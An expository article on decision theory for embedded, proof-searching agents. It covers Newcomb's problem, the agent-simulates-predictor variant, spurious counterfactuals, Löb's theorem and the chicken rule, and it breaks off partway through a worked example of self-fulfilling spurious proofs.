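# How limits on an agent's reasoning change its counterfactuals, including the agent-simulates-predictor problem

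## Newcomb's problem for an agent that can compute the prediction

In decision theory, a counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if an agent took a given action, whether or not the agent ends up taking it. An agent that chooses by comparing consequences needs a counterfactual for each of its options, so it needs a procedure for finding them. Textbook accounts usually leave this procedure out because the problem description already lists the result of each action. Any actual procedure takes time and relies on assumptions. An agent with more time or stronger assumptions may find different counterfactuals in the same description of the world and choose a different action. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem (ASP), the better-equipped agent does worse, contrary to what one would expect.

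The difficulty arises for agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such agents with "dualistic" ones, which stand outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. Its main example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that does reasonably well (under some assumptions) in every computable environment but is itself uncomputable. Dualistic models make the agent larger than its environment and tend to leave out reasoning about oneself, which an agent that is one program inside a bigger program has to do. If that agent is deterministic, it returns only one answer, so the counterfactual "if I returned the other answer" begins with a logical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such conditionals counterpossibles and hold that a decision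 theory for embedded agents needs them.

### The two boxes

William Newcomb posed the problem in 1960 but never published it, according to the notes *Newcombs problem*. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if it forecasts one-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is, in the words of Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*, "uncannily good".

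| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The usual argument for two-boxing is that the prediction has already been made, and whichever prediction was made, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. One-boxers answer that a good predictor makes only two of the four outcomes likely: one-boxing and getting $1,000,000, or two-boxing and getting $1,000. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right, and even those who favor two-boxing disagree about why. Spencer and Wells think the standard argument for two-boxing rests on a false principle, and they offer a different argument for it.

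### Drescher's variant

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) favours one-boxing in the ordinary problem. A UDT agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure produced a given answer. If the predictor works by running that same procedure, then when the procedure answers "one box", the predictor gets the same answer and fills the box.

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, described a variant in which this connection fails. The predictor knows in outline how the agent decides and how much the agent can compute, and it reasons from that instead of simulating the agent in detail. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

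1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns the forecast. Whatever the forecast is, the agent now gives it probability 1.
2. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever one conditions on. The agent supposes that it one-boxes, then supposes that it two-boxes, and the forecast is the same under both suppositions.
3. With the contents of the opaque box held constant, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The agent two-boxes.
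4. The predictor has not simulated the agent. But it knows that the agent runs UDT and will simulate the predictor, so it can go through steps 1 to 3 in outline and conclude that the agent will two-box.
5. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

Step 4 works because steps 1 to 3 lead to the same conclusion for either forecast. The predictor can therefore work out how the agent will respond before making a forecast.

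The story is consistent. The predictor correctly forecasts that the agent will take both boxes, and the agent's simulation accurately shows that forecast. When the agent considers taking one box while holding the forecast constant, it imagines a case in which the predictor is wrong, but that case never occurs.

By contrast, an agent that cannot compute the prediction knows only that the predictor is reliable, so it expects the prediction to match its choice and one-boxes. A predictor that can work this out fills the opaque box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) therefore introduces ASP as a type of problem in which more computing power appears to hurt the agent. In Drescher's version of the comparison, the agent would do better with a decision theory that leaves the clear box in this problem, provided that the predictor can work out that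 the agent will do so. Otherwise, the agent might one-box and still find the opaque box empty.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* shows the same pattern in a game without boxes. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to no more than 10. A human who knows only that the opponent, a UDT agent, is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, its best reply. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the human could not have predicted the agent in any detail.

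### A program that decides by searching for proofs

Drescher's argument is informal and depends on step 2, where the agent stops regarding the forecast as dependent on its choice. To see when an agent takes that step, we need a fully specified agent. Vladimir Slepnev described one in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), and in May 2011 he quoted Drescher's problem and examined it with an agent of the same kind.

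Slepnev's setting has two programs and no chance. The program `world()` returns a number, the payoff. Somewhere inside it calls `agent()`, which returns a number that stands for an action. The agent has the source code of both programs, its own included. Here is a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent looks through all proofs up to some greatest length, in a fixed mathematical theory, for theorems of the form "if `agent()` returns a, then `world()` returns u". It then returns the action that goes with the largest u it has found. Written out, with choices filled in where the original description is silent:

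```
def agent():
    action, value = DEFAULT, None
    for proof in proofs(THEORY, MAX_LENGTH):
        if proof shows "agent() == a implies world() == u":
            if value is None or u > value:
                action, value = a, u
    return action
```

Here A is the number that `agent()` returns, U is the number that `world()` returns, and → means "if ..., then ...". Suppose the length limit is high enough to allow the obvious proofs. If A = 1, the test in `world()` succeeds and U = 5, which proves A = 1 → U = 5. If A = 2, the test fails and U = 10, which proves A = 2 → U = 10. Both proofs use the places where `world()` calls `agent()`, but not the code of `agent()` itself. The agent compares 5 with 10 and returns 2, so `world()` returns 10.

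If the theory proves only true statements, the agent gets the payoff stated in the theorem it acts on, because taking the action makes the theorem's "if" part true. The agent has found a theorem with a payoff of 10, so it acts on one with a payoff of at least 10, and in this world only action 2 yields that much. A stray theorem that gives action 1 a higher payoff therefore can't mislead the agent into taking action 1. Slepnev's point was that a completely determined program that fully knows its own code can in this way compare options it won't take and still choose well.

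The same agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor calls `agent()`. Let action 1 be taking one box and action 2 taking both. Then A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000 are easy to prove.

Slepnev called such a program completely impractical in the discussion of his post, but in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* he asks what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost". In ASP, however, one cannot say what the agent will do without knowing how much reasoning each side can do.

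### Theories and what they prove

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. PA can also handle statements about programs, because we can encode a program and each stage of its run as numbers. If a program halts and returns 2, PA can prove that it does, since a proof can list every step of the run.

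ZFC, the standard set theory, is stronger than PA. It proves everything about numbers that PA proves, and more. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent, meaning that no proof in PA ends in 0 = 1, which PA itself does not prove if it is consistent.

The provability box □φ means that the theory in question has a proof of φ, and a subscript names the theory where it might be unclear. For example, □<sub>PA</sub>(2 + 2 = 4) is true, and "not □<sub>PA</sub>(0 = 1)" means that PA is consistent. Most of the trouble with proof-based agents comes from the difference between φ and □φ, which are easy to confuse.

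A theory is sound if it proves only true statements, which is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, because PA cannot refute that axiom, but it proves something false. ZFC proves that PA is sound. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* uses one small consequence of this, which is that ZFC has a short proof of "if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then the agent one-boxes".

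PA has no such guarantee about itself. By Löb's theorem, if a theory proves □φ → φ, where □φ means that the same theory proves φ, then it proves φ. So PA can prove that a PA proof of φ would imply φ only when it proves φ anyway. For example, take a sentence H constructed to mean "PA proves H". PA proves □H → H trivially, because H and □H are equivalent by construction. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves H, which makes H true. H is self-fulfilling in this sense, and statements about an agent's own actions can be too if the agent acts on proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) uses Löb's theorem to construct an agent that accepts 5 when it could have had 10.

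The limit also explains why the agent in the run described above cannot prove that it will return 2, although an onlooker can see that it will once it has found both theorems. If the agent could prove this, it could infer that it does not return 1, and then prove any claim about what would follow if it did. But to prove A = 2, it would have to rule out a later proof that action 1 yields more than 10. The onlooker rules this out by trusting PA to prove nothing false, and PA does not prove that about itself. A reader worked this out in the comments on Slepnev's post.

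Finally, some models give the agent a halting oracle, an idealised device that determines whether a given program ever stops. Given a program that searches for a proof of φ and stops only if it finds one, the oracle determines whether φ is provable, however long the proof. No computer can do this for every φ. The oracle can settle whether PA is consistent, for example, in a single call. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* spells out the consistency of PA as the claim that no natural number encodes a proof of a contradiction. If the claim is true, a search that tries the numbers one by one would never finish.

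### Why an untaken action implies every outcome

In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. In the earlier world that pays 5 or 10, if the agent returns 2, then A is not 1. A = 1 → U = 5 is therefore true, but so are A = 1 → U = 0 and A = 1 → U = 100.

These odd conditionals are provable as well as true. The agent halts, so PA has a proof of A = 2 that writes out the agent's entire run. A = 2 implies A ≠ 1, which in turn implies A = 1 → U = u for any u. Slepnev (2012) explains in *A model of UDT without proof limits* that the agent must therefore be prevented from finding such a proof before it chooses. The agent can't reach the proof just described, because its run includes its search through all the shorter proofs, which makes a transcript of the run too long. The danger comes from shorter proofs that establish the same conclusion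 in another way.

A spurious counterfactual is a provable statement "if I do a, I get u" that holds only because the agent provably does not do a. Suppose action 1 yields 5 and action 2 would yield 10. The agent first proves A = 1 → U = 5, then proves the spurious A = 2 → U = 0. If it stops there, it compares 5 with 0 and returns 1. The spurious statement is then true because A = 2 is false, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10 without believing anything false. Later experience won't correct it, because it never sees what action 2 would have yielded.

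So it is not enough for the agent's source of counterfactuals to be truthful. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post gives an example in which action 1 yields 1,000 and any other action yields 5. If an adviser reports that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies a payoff of 5, an agent that trusts the adviser takes action 2 and receives 5. Both reports are then true, the first because the agent did not take action 1, but the agent receives 995 less than it could have.

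*Controlling Constant Programs* (Vladimir Nesov, 2010) describes one protection against spurious proofs, under the heading that consequences appear consistent. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem proved both A = 2 → U = 1,000 and A = 2 → U = 2,000. Since U cannot have two values, these together prove A ≠ 2. From this, a few more lines prove that A = 2 leads to a payoff of a trillion, so the agent takes action 2, and the theory has proved a falsehood. A sound theory therefore gives the agent at most one payoff for each action, provided that the length limit leaves room for the extra lines. That payoff may still not be the intended one. Finding the intended proof rules out spurious ones, but if that proof exceeds the length limit, or the agent stops before reaching it, the agent can find a spurious one instead.

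### Same function, different program

Different programs can compute the same function. Suppose one program consists of the line `return 2`, and another checks every even number from 4 to 10<sup>18</sup> and returns 2 if each is the sum of two primes and 1 otherwise. Computers have carried out that check and every number passed, so both programs return 2. PA has a very short proof of this for the first program. For the second, the obvious proof works through all of the roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> cases, and a short proof would seem to require a new insight into prime numbers. PA proves the output of every program that halts, so an agent with no limit on proof length could establish what both programs return. But an agent limited to proofs of a million lines can know what the first program returns and have no idea what the second returns.

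An agent's behaviour can also depend on how the world program is written. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* considers a world with the same payoffs that performs a long, complicated calculation before it pays the 10. The intended proof for action 2 now has to get through the calculation, while a spurious proof in favour of action 1 can ignore it. Nor should an agent treat all worlds with equal output alike. If the agent returns 2, the world that pays 5 or 10 returns 10, and so does a world whose whole text is `return 10`, but the agent's choice matters only in the first. For this reason Slepnev accepts that his proof of good behaviour may break when someone replaces the world program with an equivalent one.

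Predictors bring the point home. Nesov rewrites Newcomb's problem so that the opaque box depends on a separate program, `agent2()`, which returns the same answer as `agent()` but need not resemble it in any other way:

```
def world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    clear = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + clear
```

If the agent proves that the two programs agree, without finding out what either returns, it can prove that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one box. If it instead runs `agent2()` and sees that it returns 2, it proves A = 1 → U = 0 and A = 2 → U = 1,000, and it takes both boxes. This is Drescher's step 2 in the form of theorems. An agent that proved both that the programs agree and that `agent2()` returns 2 would have proved its own action in advance, and A = 1 would then imply any payoff. The forecast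 is correct in every case, because `agent2()` returns whatever `agent()` returns. The action depends on which facts about `agent2()` the agent can prove, and in what order.

### The settings of a proof-based agent

We therefore can't work out what "an agent that searches for proofs" will do until we specify six settings.

| Setting | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The axioms from which proofs start | PA, or the stronger ZFC |
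| Length bound | The longest proof that the agent examines | Proofs up to length N; no bound with a halting oracle |
| Search order | Which actions, outcomes and proofs the agent tries first, and when it stops | Look for a payoff of $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and act on the first proof |
| Tie-break | The choice between actions with equal proven outcomes | The action whose proof came up first |
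| Default action | What the agent does if the search finds nothing | Take both boxes |
| Chicken rule | Whether the agent does a at once on proving that it does not do a | Absent from the 2010 agent; present in Slepnev's 2012 agent |

The table uses the search order and default of the agents in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. The program shown earlier instead goes through every proof up to the limit and compares at the end. The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* stops collecting proofs once it has at least one for each action.

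The chicken rule has its effect without ever being triggered. Suppose the agent could find a proof in the theory that it does not take action 1. It would then take action 1, making the theorem false. A sound theory therefore has no such proof within the agent's reach. This also rules out spurious counterfactuals about action 1 wherever the intended theorem is within reach, because an intended and a spurious payoff for the same action together prove that the agent does not take it.

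The default action can affect the payoff more than the agent's reasoning does. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simply calls `agent()`, and the length bound is so low that the agent finds no proof at all. The agent then gets $1,000 if its default is two-boxing and $1,000,000 if its default is one-boxing. A predictor that wants to forecast the action also has to know how the agent breaks ties, even though the agent expects the same payoff from each tied action. Slepnev's 2010 description specifies neither the default nor the tie-breaking rule. The program above has to specify both. It leaves the value of `DEFAULT` to the programmer, and it compares payoffs with "greater than", so the earliest of several equally good proofs decides, although "greater than or equal to" would have worked as well.

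## How search order and tie-breaks decide the action

A proof-based agent with a halting oracle has no limit on proof length, so no intended proof is too long for it to find. It can still take the worse of two payoffs, depending on the order in which it tries outcomes and on how it breaks ties.

The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem, which is the earlier world with the actions renamed. As before, A is the action the agent returns and U is the payoff. If the agent returns `five`, U is 5, and if it returns `ten`, U is 10.

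### A proof that the agent takes the five

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, sets out how the agent can end up with 5. PA proves each of these lines:

1. A = five → U = 5. This follows from the code of the world.
2. □(A = five → U = 5), because PA can check the proof of line 1.
3. (∗) The agent finds that proof and records a payoff of 5 for `five`.
4. □(A = five) → □(A ≠ ten), because the agent returns only one action.
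5. □(A = five) → □(A = ten → U = 0), because a false "if" part implies anything.
6. (∗) □(A = five) → the agent finds the proof of A = ten → U = 0 and records 0 for `ten`.
7. □(A = five) → A = five, because the agent compares 5 with 0.
8. A = five, from line 7 by Löb's theorem.

Line 7 only establishes that a proof of A = five would lead the agent to return `five`. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A = five. PA is sound, so the agent does return `five`.

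The lines marked (∗) depend on the agent knowing its own search order. If PA proves that the agent returns `five`, it proves A = ten → U = 0, but it also proves A = ten → U = 10 and A = ten → U = 1,000. Line 6 holds only if the agent tries 0 before any other payoff for `ten` and PA can prove that it does. Line 3 depends on the same kind of knowledge about the search for `five`. Without this requirement, swapping the two actions in the argument would also prove A = ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

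*Embedded Agency* gives a shorter version. Let P be the sentence "if the agent returns `five` it gets 5, and if it returns `ten` it gets 0". If the agent finds a proof of P, it returns `five`. The first half of P is then true because the world pays 5, and the second half because the agent does not return `ten`. So □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA proves P. This version also assumes that the agent would act on the proof of P before finding a different one.

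### Two numbers for each action

Since the search order matters this much, Benson-Tilsen asks what an agent with a simple, known order will do. The agent has a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes down the list, asks the oracle about each payoff, and records the first one that PA can prove:

```
def agent():
    recorded = {}
    for a in ACTIONS:
        for u in ORDER[a]:
            if PA_proves("agent() == a implies world() == u"):
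                recorded[a] = u
                break
    return best(recorded, TIE_BREAK)
```

To predict this agent, we need only two numbers for each action a: its true payoff u(a) and the first payoff f(a) on the agent's list for a. If PA proves that the agent does not take a, then it proves every payoff for a, so the agent's first query succeeds and it records f(a). If PA does not prove this, the true payoff is the only provable one, and the agent records u(a). We can also carry out this argument within PA, which lets us apply Löb's theorem.

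Say that one payoff *beats* another if it is larger, or if the two are equal and the tie-break favours its action. Benson-Tilsen then defines three relations:

- Action a is **above** action b if u(a) beats u(b). Otherwise a is **below** b.
- Action a **dominates** action b if u(a) and f(a) both beat f(b).
- Action a is **safe** if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

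A proof that the agent avoids b would be self-fulfilling when another action a dominates b. Given such a proof, the agent records f(b) as the value of b. It records either u(a) or f(a) as the value of a, and both are greater than f(b), so it avoids b.

The theorem is that the agent takes the only safe action. To prove this, suppose the agent takes a. PA is sound, so it does not prove A ≠ a, and the agent records u(a).

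If an action b is above a, the agent cannot have recorded u(b), because u(b) beats u(a) and the agent would then not have taken a. So it recorded f(b), and u(a) beats f(b). If a does not dominate b, then f(b) must beat f(a). PA can then prove that if □(A ≠ a), the agent records f(a) for a and f(b) for b, so b beats a and A ≠ a. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ a. But the agent takes a, which contradicts PA's soundness. Therefore a dominates b.

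Suppose that an action b below a dominates a. If □(A ≠ a), the agent records f(a) for a, and whatever it records for b beats f(a), so A ≠ a. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of A ≠ a, which leads to the same contradiction. So no action below a dominates it, and a is safe.

No action other than *a* can be safe, because *a* dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates *a*.

By the theorem, an agent with two actions takes the lower one exactly when it dominates the higher one. With more actions, we can go through them once, using the same test to compare each new action with the current winner, and the agent takes the last winner. Suppose that three actions actually yield 5, 8 and 10, and that the agent's lists for them start with 6, 0 and 3. The agent takes the worst action, the one that yields 5, because it dominates the other two: 5 and 6 are both greater than 0 and 3.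 If the last list starts with 7 instead of 3 and the world stays the same, neither of the other actions dominates the one that yields 10, so the agent takes that one.

### Four settings of one agent

Suppose the possible payoffs in the 5-and-10 problem are 0, 5 and 10. Since u(five) = 5 and u(ten) = 10, `ten` is above `five`. The agent gets 5 if `five` dominates `ten`, and 10 otherwise.

| Setting | f(five) | f(ten) | Ties go to | Does u(five) beat f(ten)? | Does f(five) beat f(ten)? | Payoff |
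|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | 0 | 0 | `ten` | Yes | No, the tie goes to `ten` | 10 |
| (ii) | 0 | 0 | `five` | Yes | Yes, by the tie-break | 5 |
| (iii) | 5 | 0 | `ten` | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| (iv) | 10 | 10 | Either | No | Depends on the tie-break | 10 |

The eight-line derivation needs setting (iii). There, the agent tries 5 first for `five`, which justifies line 3, and 0 first for `ten`, which justifies line 6.

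Settings (i) and (ii) differ only in the tie-break, and the same form of argument works in PA for both. In setting (ii), suppose □(A ≠ ten). The agent then records 0 for `ten`, and either 0 or 5 for `five`. If it records 5, `five` wins outright, and if it records 0, `five` wins the tie, so A ≠ ten in both cases. PA therefore proves □(A ≠ ten) → A ≠ ten. Löb's theorem then yields A ≠ ten, so the agent gets 5.

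In setting (i), suppose □(A ≠ five). The agent records 0 for `five`, and either 0 or 10 for `ten`, so `ten` wins outright or by the tie-break. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ five. The agent gets 10, but it has compared 10 with a spurious 0 for `five` instead of the true payoff of 5.

The agent gets the good result in setting (i) only by luck. If both lists start with 0 and every true payoff is positive, the agent chooses the action that wins ties, whatever the payoffs are. If we change the world so that `five` yields 10 and `ten` yields 5, the same agent still returns `ten` and gets 5. Someone who tested it only on the original world would wrongly conclude that it compares payoffs correctly.

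### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov's remedy is the chicken rule, a clause that runs before the search for payoffs. Nesov worked it out in April 2011 and phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Following the rule is also called playing chicken with the universe.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built the clause into an agent with three steps:

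1. If the theory proves A ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that the theory proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

The derivation for the 5-and-10 problem now fails at line 7. If PA proved A = five, it would also prove A ≠ ten, and step 1 would make the agent return `ten`. A proof of A = five would no longer lead to A = five, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

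Slepnev shows that this agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor calls `agent()`. The theory proves the intended payoffs from the world's code alone, and step 1 prevents a sound theory from proving any others.

Slepnev's earlier agent needed a length limit, which he calls a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines it. The agent with an oracle needs no such limit and takes whichever action the theory proves to be best, if there is such an action. Its choice also depends less on how the programmer wrote the world program. If the theory proves that a rewritten program is equivalent to the original, the agent makes the same choice in both.

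The rule does not require an oracle, though having one is convenient. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, a later rediscovery of the rule, describes an agent that searches through proofs one at a time and takes an action as soon as it proves that it does not take that action. This rules out short proofs that the agent avoids the action, but without an oracle, the extent of the protection depends on the lengths of the proofs.

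### Searching from the greatest outcome down

Setting (iv) has no chicken rule, but the agent gets 10 however it breaks ties. Starting each list with the greatest possible payoff has much the same effect as the rule. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record the greatest payoff for that action, and no other action could rank higher.

When payoffs have no upper limit, Benson-Tilsen puts a formal symbol ∞ at the top of each list and counts it as larger than every number. If PA proved A ≠ a for some action a, the agent would record ∞ for a and would then have to take an action with ∞ recorded. But the agent records ∞ only for actions that PA proves it does not take, so PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it proves no such statement, and the agent records the true payoff for every action.

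Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an agent that searches in this order. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, tries each action for each outcome, and returns the first action it can prove leads to that outcome. If PA proves that the agent avoids some action, PA also proves that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent then returns an action that PA proves leads to the best outcome. Since PA is sound, this is not the avoided action, and it really yields the best outcome.

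So the agent may still find spurious counterfactuals, but only harmless ones. In setting (iv) with ties going to `ten`, PA proves A ≠ five and the agent records a spurious payoff of 10 for `five`. It still returns `ten` and gets the highest possible payoff.

The protection depends on the agent reasoning about its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to a different program, which always returns Low. High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that returning Med would yield 3. If the search tries Med before High, it selects Med as the program's best option. The program does not change its output in response to a proof that it avoids Med, so the proof remains valid.

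Benson-Tilsen also shows that no other starting points guarantee the best available payoff. Suppose action b has the lowest starting value, after tie-breaks, and that value is 100. Choose a world in which another action a yields 101 and b yields 1,000. Then u(a) beats f(b), because 101 is more than 100, and f(a) beats f(b), because f(b) is the lowest starting value. So a dominates b, and the agent does not take b. The same construction works for any finite starting value, so every list has to start with ∞.

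Benson-Tilsen also states the result for capped payoffs, with the greatest payoff in place of ∞, but omits one exception. The proof needs a payoff for a that beats f(b) but is less than what b could yield. No such payoff exists if b wins every tie and its list starts with the second-greatest payoff, while all the other lists start with the greatest. The agent then still gets the best available payoff in every world.

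### Why every optimal agent plays chicken

These results cover agents that go down fixed lists. A later theorem covers any algorithm that chooses based on what the oracle reports about the consequences of its actions. In a world where PA can prove the true payoff of each action, either exactly one payoff is provable for an action, or every payoff is provable because PA proves that the agent does not take that action.

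A *consequence profile* lists these reports, with a number where one payoff is provable and the symbol ⊥ where all of them are. In the 5-and-10 problem, the profile (5, ⊥) means that the oracle confirms only 5 for `five` and confirms everything for `ten`. The theorem assumes that the agent would return some action for every possible profile. Its choice can then be worked out in four steps:

1. Start with the profile in which every entry is ⊥.
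2. See which action the agent would return if the oracle gave that profile.
3. Replace the entry for that action with its true payoff, and look again at what the agent would return.
4. Repeat until the agent returns an action whose true payoff is already in the profile. The agent really takes this action, and the last profile is what the oracle really reports.

Here is the procedure for the four settings and for an agent with the chicken rule that checks `five` first. Each profile lists the entry for `five`, then the entry for `ten`.

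| Agent | On (⊥, ⊥) | Next profile | Next profile | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | `ten` | (⊥, 10): `ten` | | `ten` |
| (ii) | `five` | (5, ⊥): `five` | | `five` |
| (iii) | `five` | (5, ⊥): `five` | | `five` |
| (iv), ties to `five` | `five` | (5, ⊥): `ten` | (5, 10): `ten` | `ten` |
| Chicken rule | `five` | (5, ⊥): `ten` | (5, 10): `ten` | `ten` |

The second row shows why the procedure works. PA proves that if □(A ≠ ten), then the entry for `ten` is ⊥, so the profile is either (⊥, ⊥) or (5, ⊥). Agent (ii) returns `five` on both, so PA proves □(A ≠ ten) → A ≠ ten, and by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ ten. With the chicken rule the argument fails, because the agent returns `ten` on (5, ⊥).

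Suppose that payoffs have no upper limit and that an agent gets the best payoff in every simple world, meaning every world that just looks up the agent's action in a table. Then in these worlds the procedure can stop only when every entry is a number. If it stopped while some action b still had the entry ⊥, the payoff of b would not have affected the agent's choice. We could then change the table to give b a higher payoff than every other action, and the procedure would run exactly as before. The agent would miss the best payoff, which contradicts the assumption.

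While any entry is still ⊥, the agent must follow the chicken rule, which is to return an action whose entry is ⊥, meaning one that PA proves the agent does not take. Once every entry is a number, the agent must return the action with the largest number. An optimal agent has some freedom in the order it checks actions, but that order can depend only on the payoffs of actions it has already checked. The theorem does not rule out an optimal agent that would run forever on a profile that never comes up.

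### Worlds that contain another reasoner

Benson-Tilsen's theorem and the uniqueness result both assume a halting oracle and a transparent world. With the oracle, the agent finds a proof whenever one exists, which the lines marked (∗) require. A world is transparent if PA proves the true payoff of each action. Benson-Tilsen also assumes that the payoff depends only on the agent's action.

ASP as it stands satisfies none of these assumptions. In ASP, one side has more computing power than the other, and an unlimited oracle removes the agent's limits. The contents of the opaque box depend on what the predictor can work out about the agent's program, so two programs that both one-box may get different payoffs. Transparency can also fail when another part of the world searches for proofs.

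Suppose a predictor with its own oracle fills the opaque box exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. Let A = 1 mean one-boxing, A = 2 mean two-boxing, and U be the agent's payoff in dollars. Write □(A = 1) for "PA proves A = 1". Two-boxing pays $1,000 only if the opaque box is empty. Now suppose PA proved A = 2 → U = 1,000. Then PA would also prove □(A = 1) → A = 1, because if □(A = 1) holds, the box is full, so U is not 1,000 and the agent does not two-box. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove A = 1. PA can therefore prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 only if it also proves that the agent does not two-box. In that case the statement about the payoff is spurious, and an agent with the chicken rule never finds it.

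The underlying problem is that PA cannot prove that a search for a PA proof will fail. If PA were inconsistent, every such search would succeed, so proving that one fails would prove PA consistent, which PA cannot do. Soares and Fallenstein likewise warn that their agent may fail when other agents search for proofs about what it will do. A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* distinguishes "fair" problems, in which the intended statements have easy proofs, from "unfair" ones such as ASP and the Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs, but gives no good account of the unfair ones.

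### The cost in self-knowledge

Even for fair problems, Benson-Tilsen does not consider the chicken rule fully satisfactory, because the agent seems to deliberately undermine its own self-knowledge. The agent's theory can never prove that the agent avoids an action, even when this is obvious to an onlooker. An onlooker with a stronger theory that proves the agent's theory sound can follow Slepnev's argument and predict the choice. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

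The uniqueness result partly answers this objection. Every agent that consults such an oracle, always returns an action, and does well in all simple worlds lacks the same knowledge about itself. Benson-Tilsen takes the 2014 result as "some small evidence" that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs cannot avoid this limitation. That is a reason to study agents who are uncertain about logical facts.

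*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection, that the rule blocks proofs about the action but not about things that accompany it. Suppose that an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and never pictures a number at any other time. We prove from brain scans that it will picture 5. If it chose 10, it would picture 10, which is a contradiction, so we can prove that choosing 10 yields any payoff we like. A similar case replaces the mental picture with a perfect predictor's forecast.

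The objection fails against an agent with an oracle. If the theory proves that the agent pictures only 5, and also that choosing 10 would involve picturing 10, then it proves that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle reports every provable statement, so an agent following the rule would then choose 10, and the theory would be unsound. The scans therefore cannot support such a proof if the theory is sound and the agent follows the rule. The objection is stronger when the agent's search for proofs that it avoids an action is limited, because the agent may then find the spurious payoff without combining the two facts. The author's broader complaint also stands, since the rule blocks one kind of contradiction without defining how to construct a counterfactual, and it still allows some odd ones.

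The chicken rule is also hard to carry over to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent might compute an action's expected payoff by conditioning on the statement that it takes the action, but this fails if the statement has probability zero. The closest equivalent of the rule would have the agent immediately take any action with probability zero. Benson-Tilsen points out that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, due to Paul Christiano and colleagues, this may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal. A little uncertainty about the world doesn't remove the original problem either. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that is 95% certain of facing the 5-and-10 problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

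## How length and time limits decide which proof is found

An agent without a halting oracle examines only some proofs, so its action depends on which ones it reaches. It can get the worse payoff even if its theory is sound and every proof it examines is valid. Slepnev built the standard example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, after Benja Fallenstein had pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

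### An agent that accepts any valid proof

The agent in Slepnev's example receives a proof P from outside and checks it. If P is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides in some other way. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action.

The obvious way to write this is to have the world call `agent(P)`, where P proves something about `agent(P)`. But then P would have to contain a statement that contains all of P, and no proof is long enough for that. Slepnev therefore adds a short program, `Q()`, that generates the proof, so that statements can mention the program instead of its output:

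```
def world():
    if agent(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10

def agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
       "agent(Q()) == a implies world() == u, and
        agent(Q()) != a implies world() <= u":
        return a
    ...  # decide in some other way

def Q():
    for proof in all_proofs(PA):
        if proof proves X:
            return proof
```

X is the statement "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 5, and if the agent returns anything else, the world returns at most 5". A programmer reading the payoffs would say the second half is false, because the world would return 10 if the agent returned 2. X and Q refer to each other, which is possible because a program can contain a description of its own code.

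The argument that the agent takes 5 has five steps:

1. Suppose that PA proves X. Q goes through all proofs, so it eventually returns a proof of X.
2. The proof is valid, and X has the form that the agent accepts, with a = 1 and u = 5. The agent returns 1.
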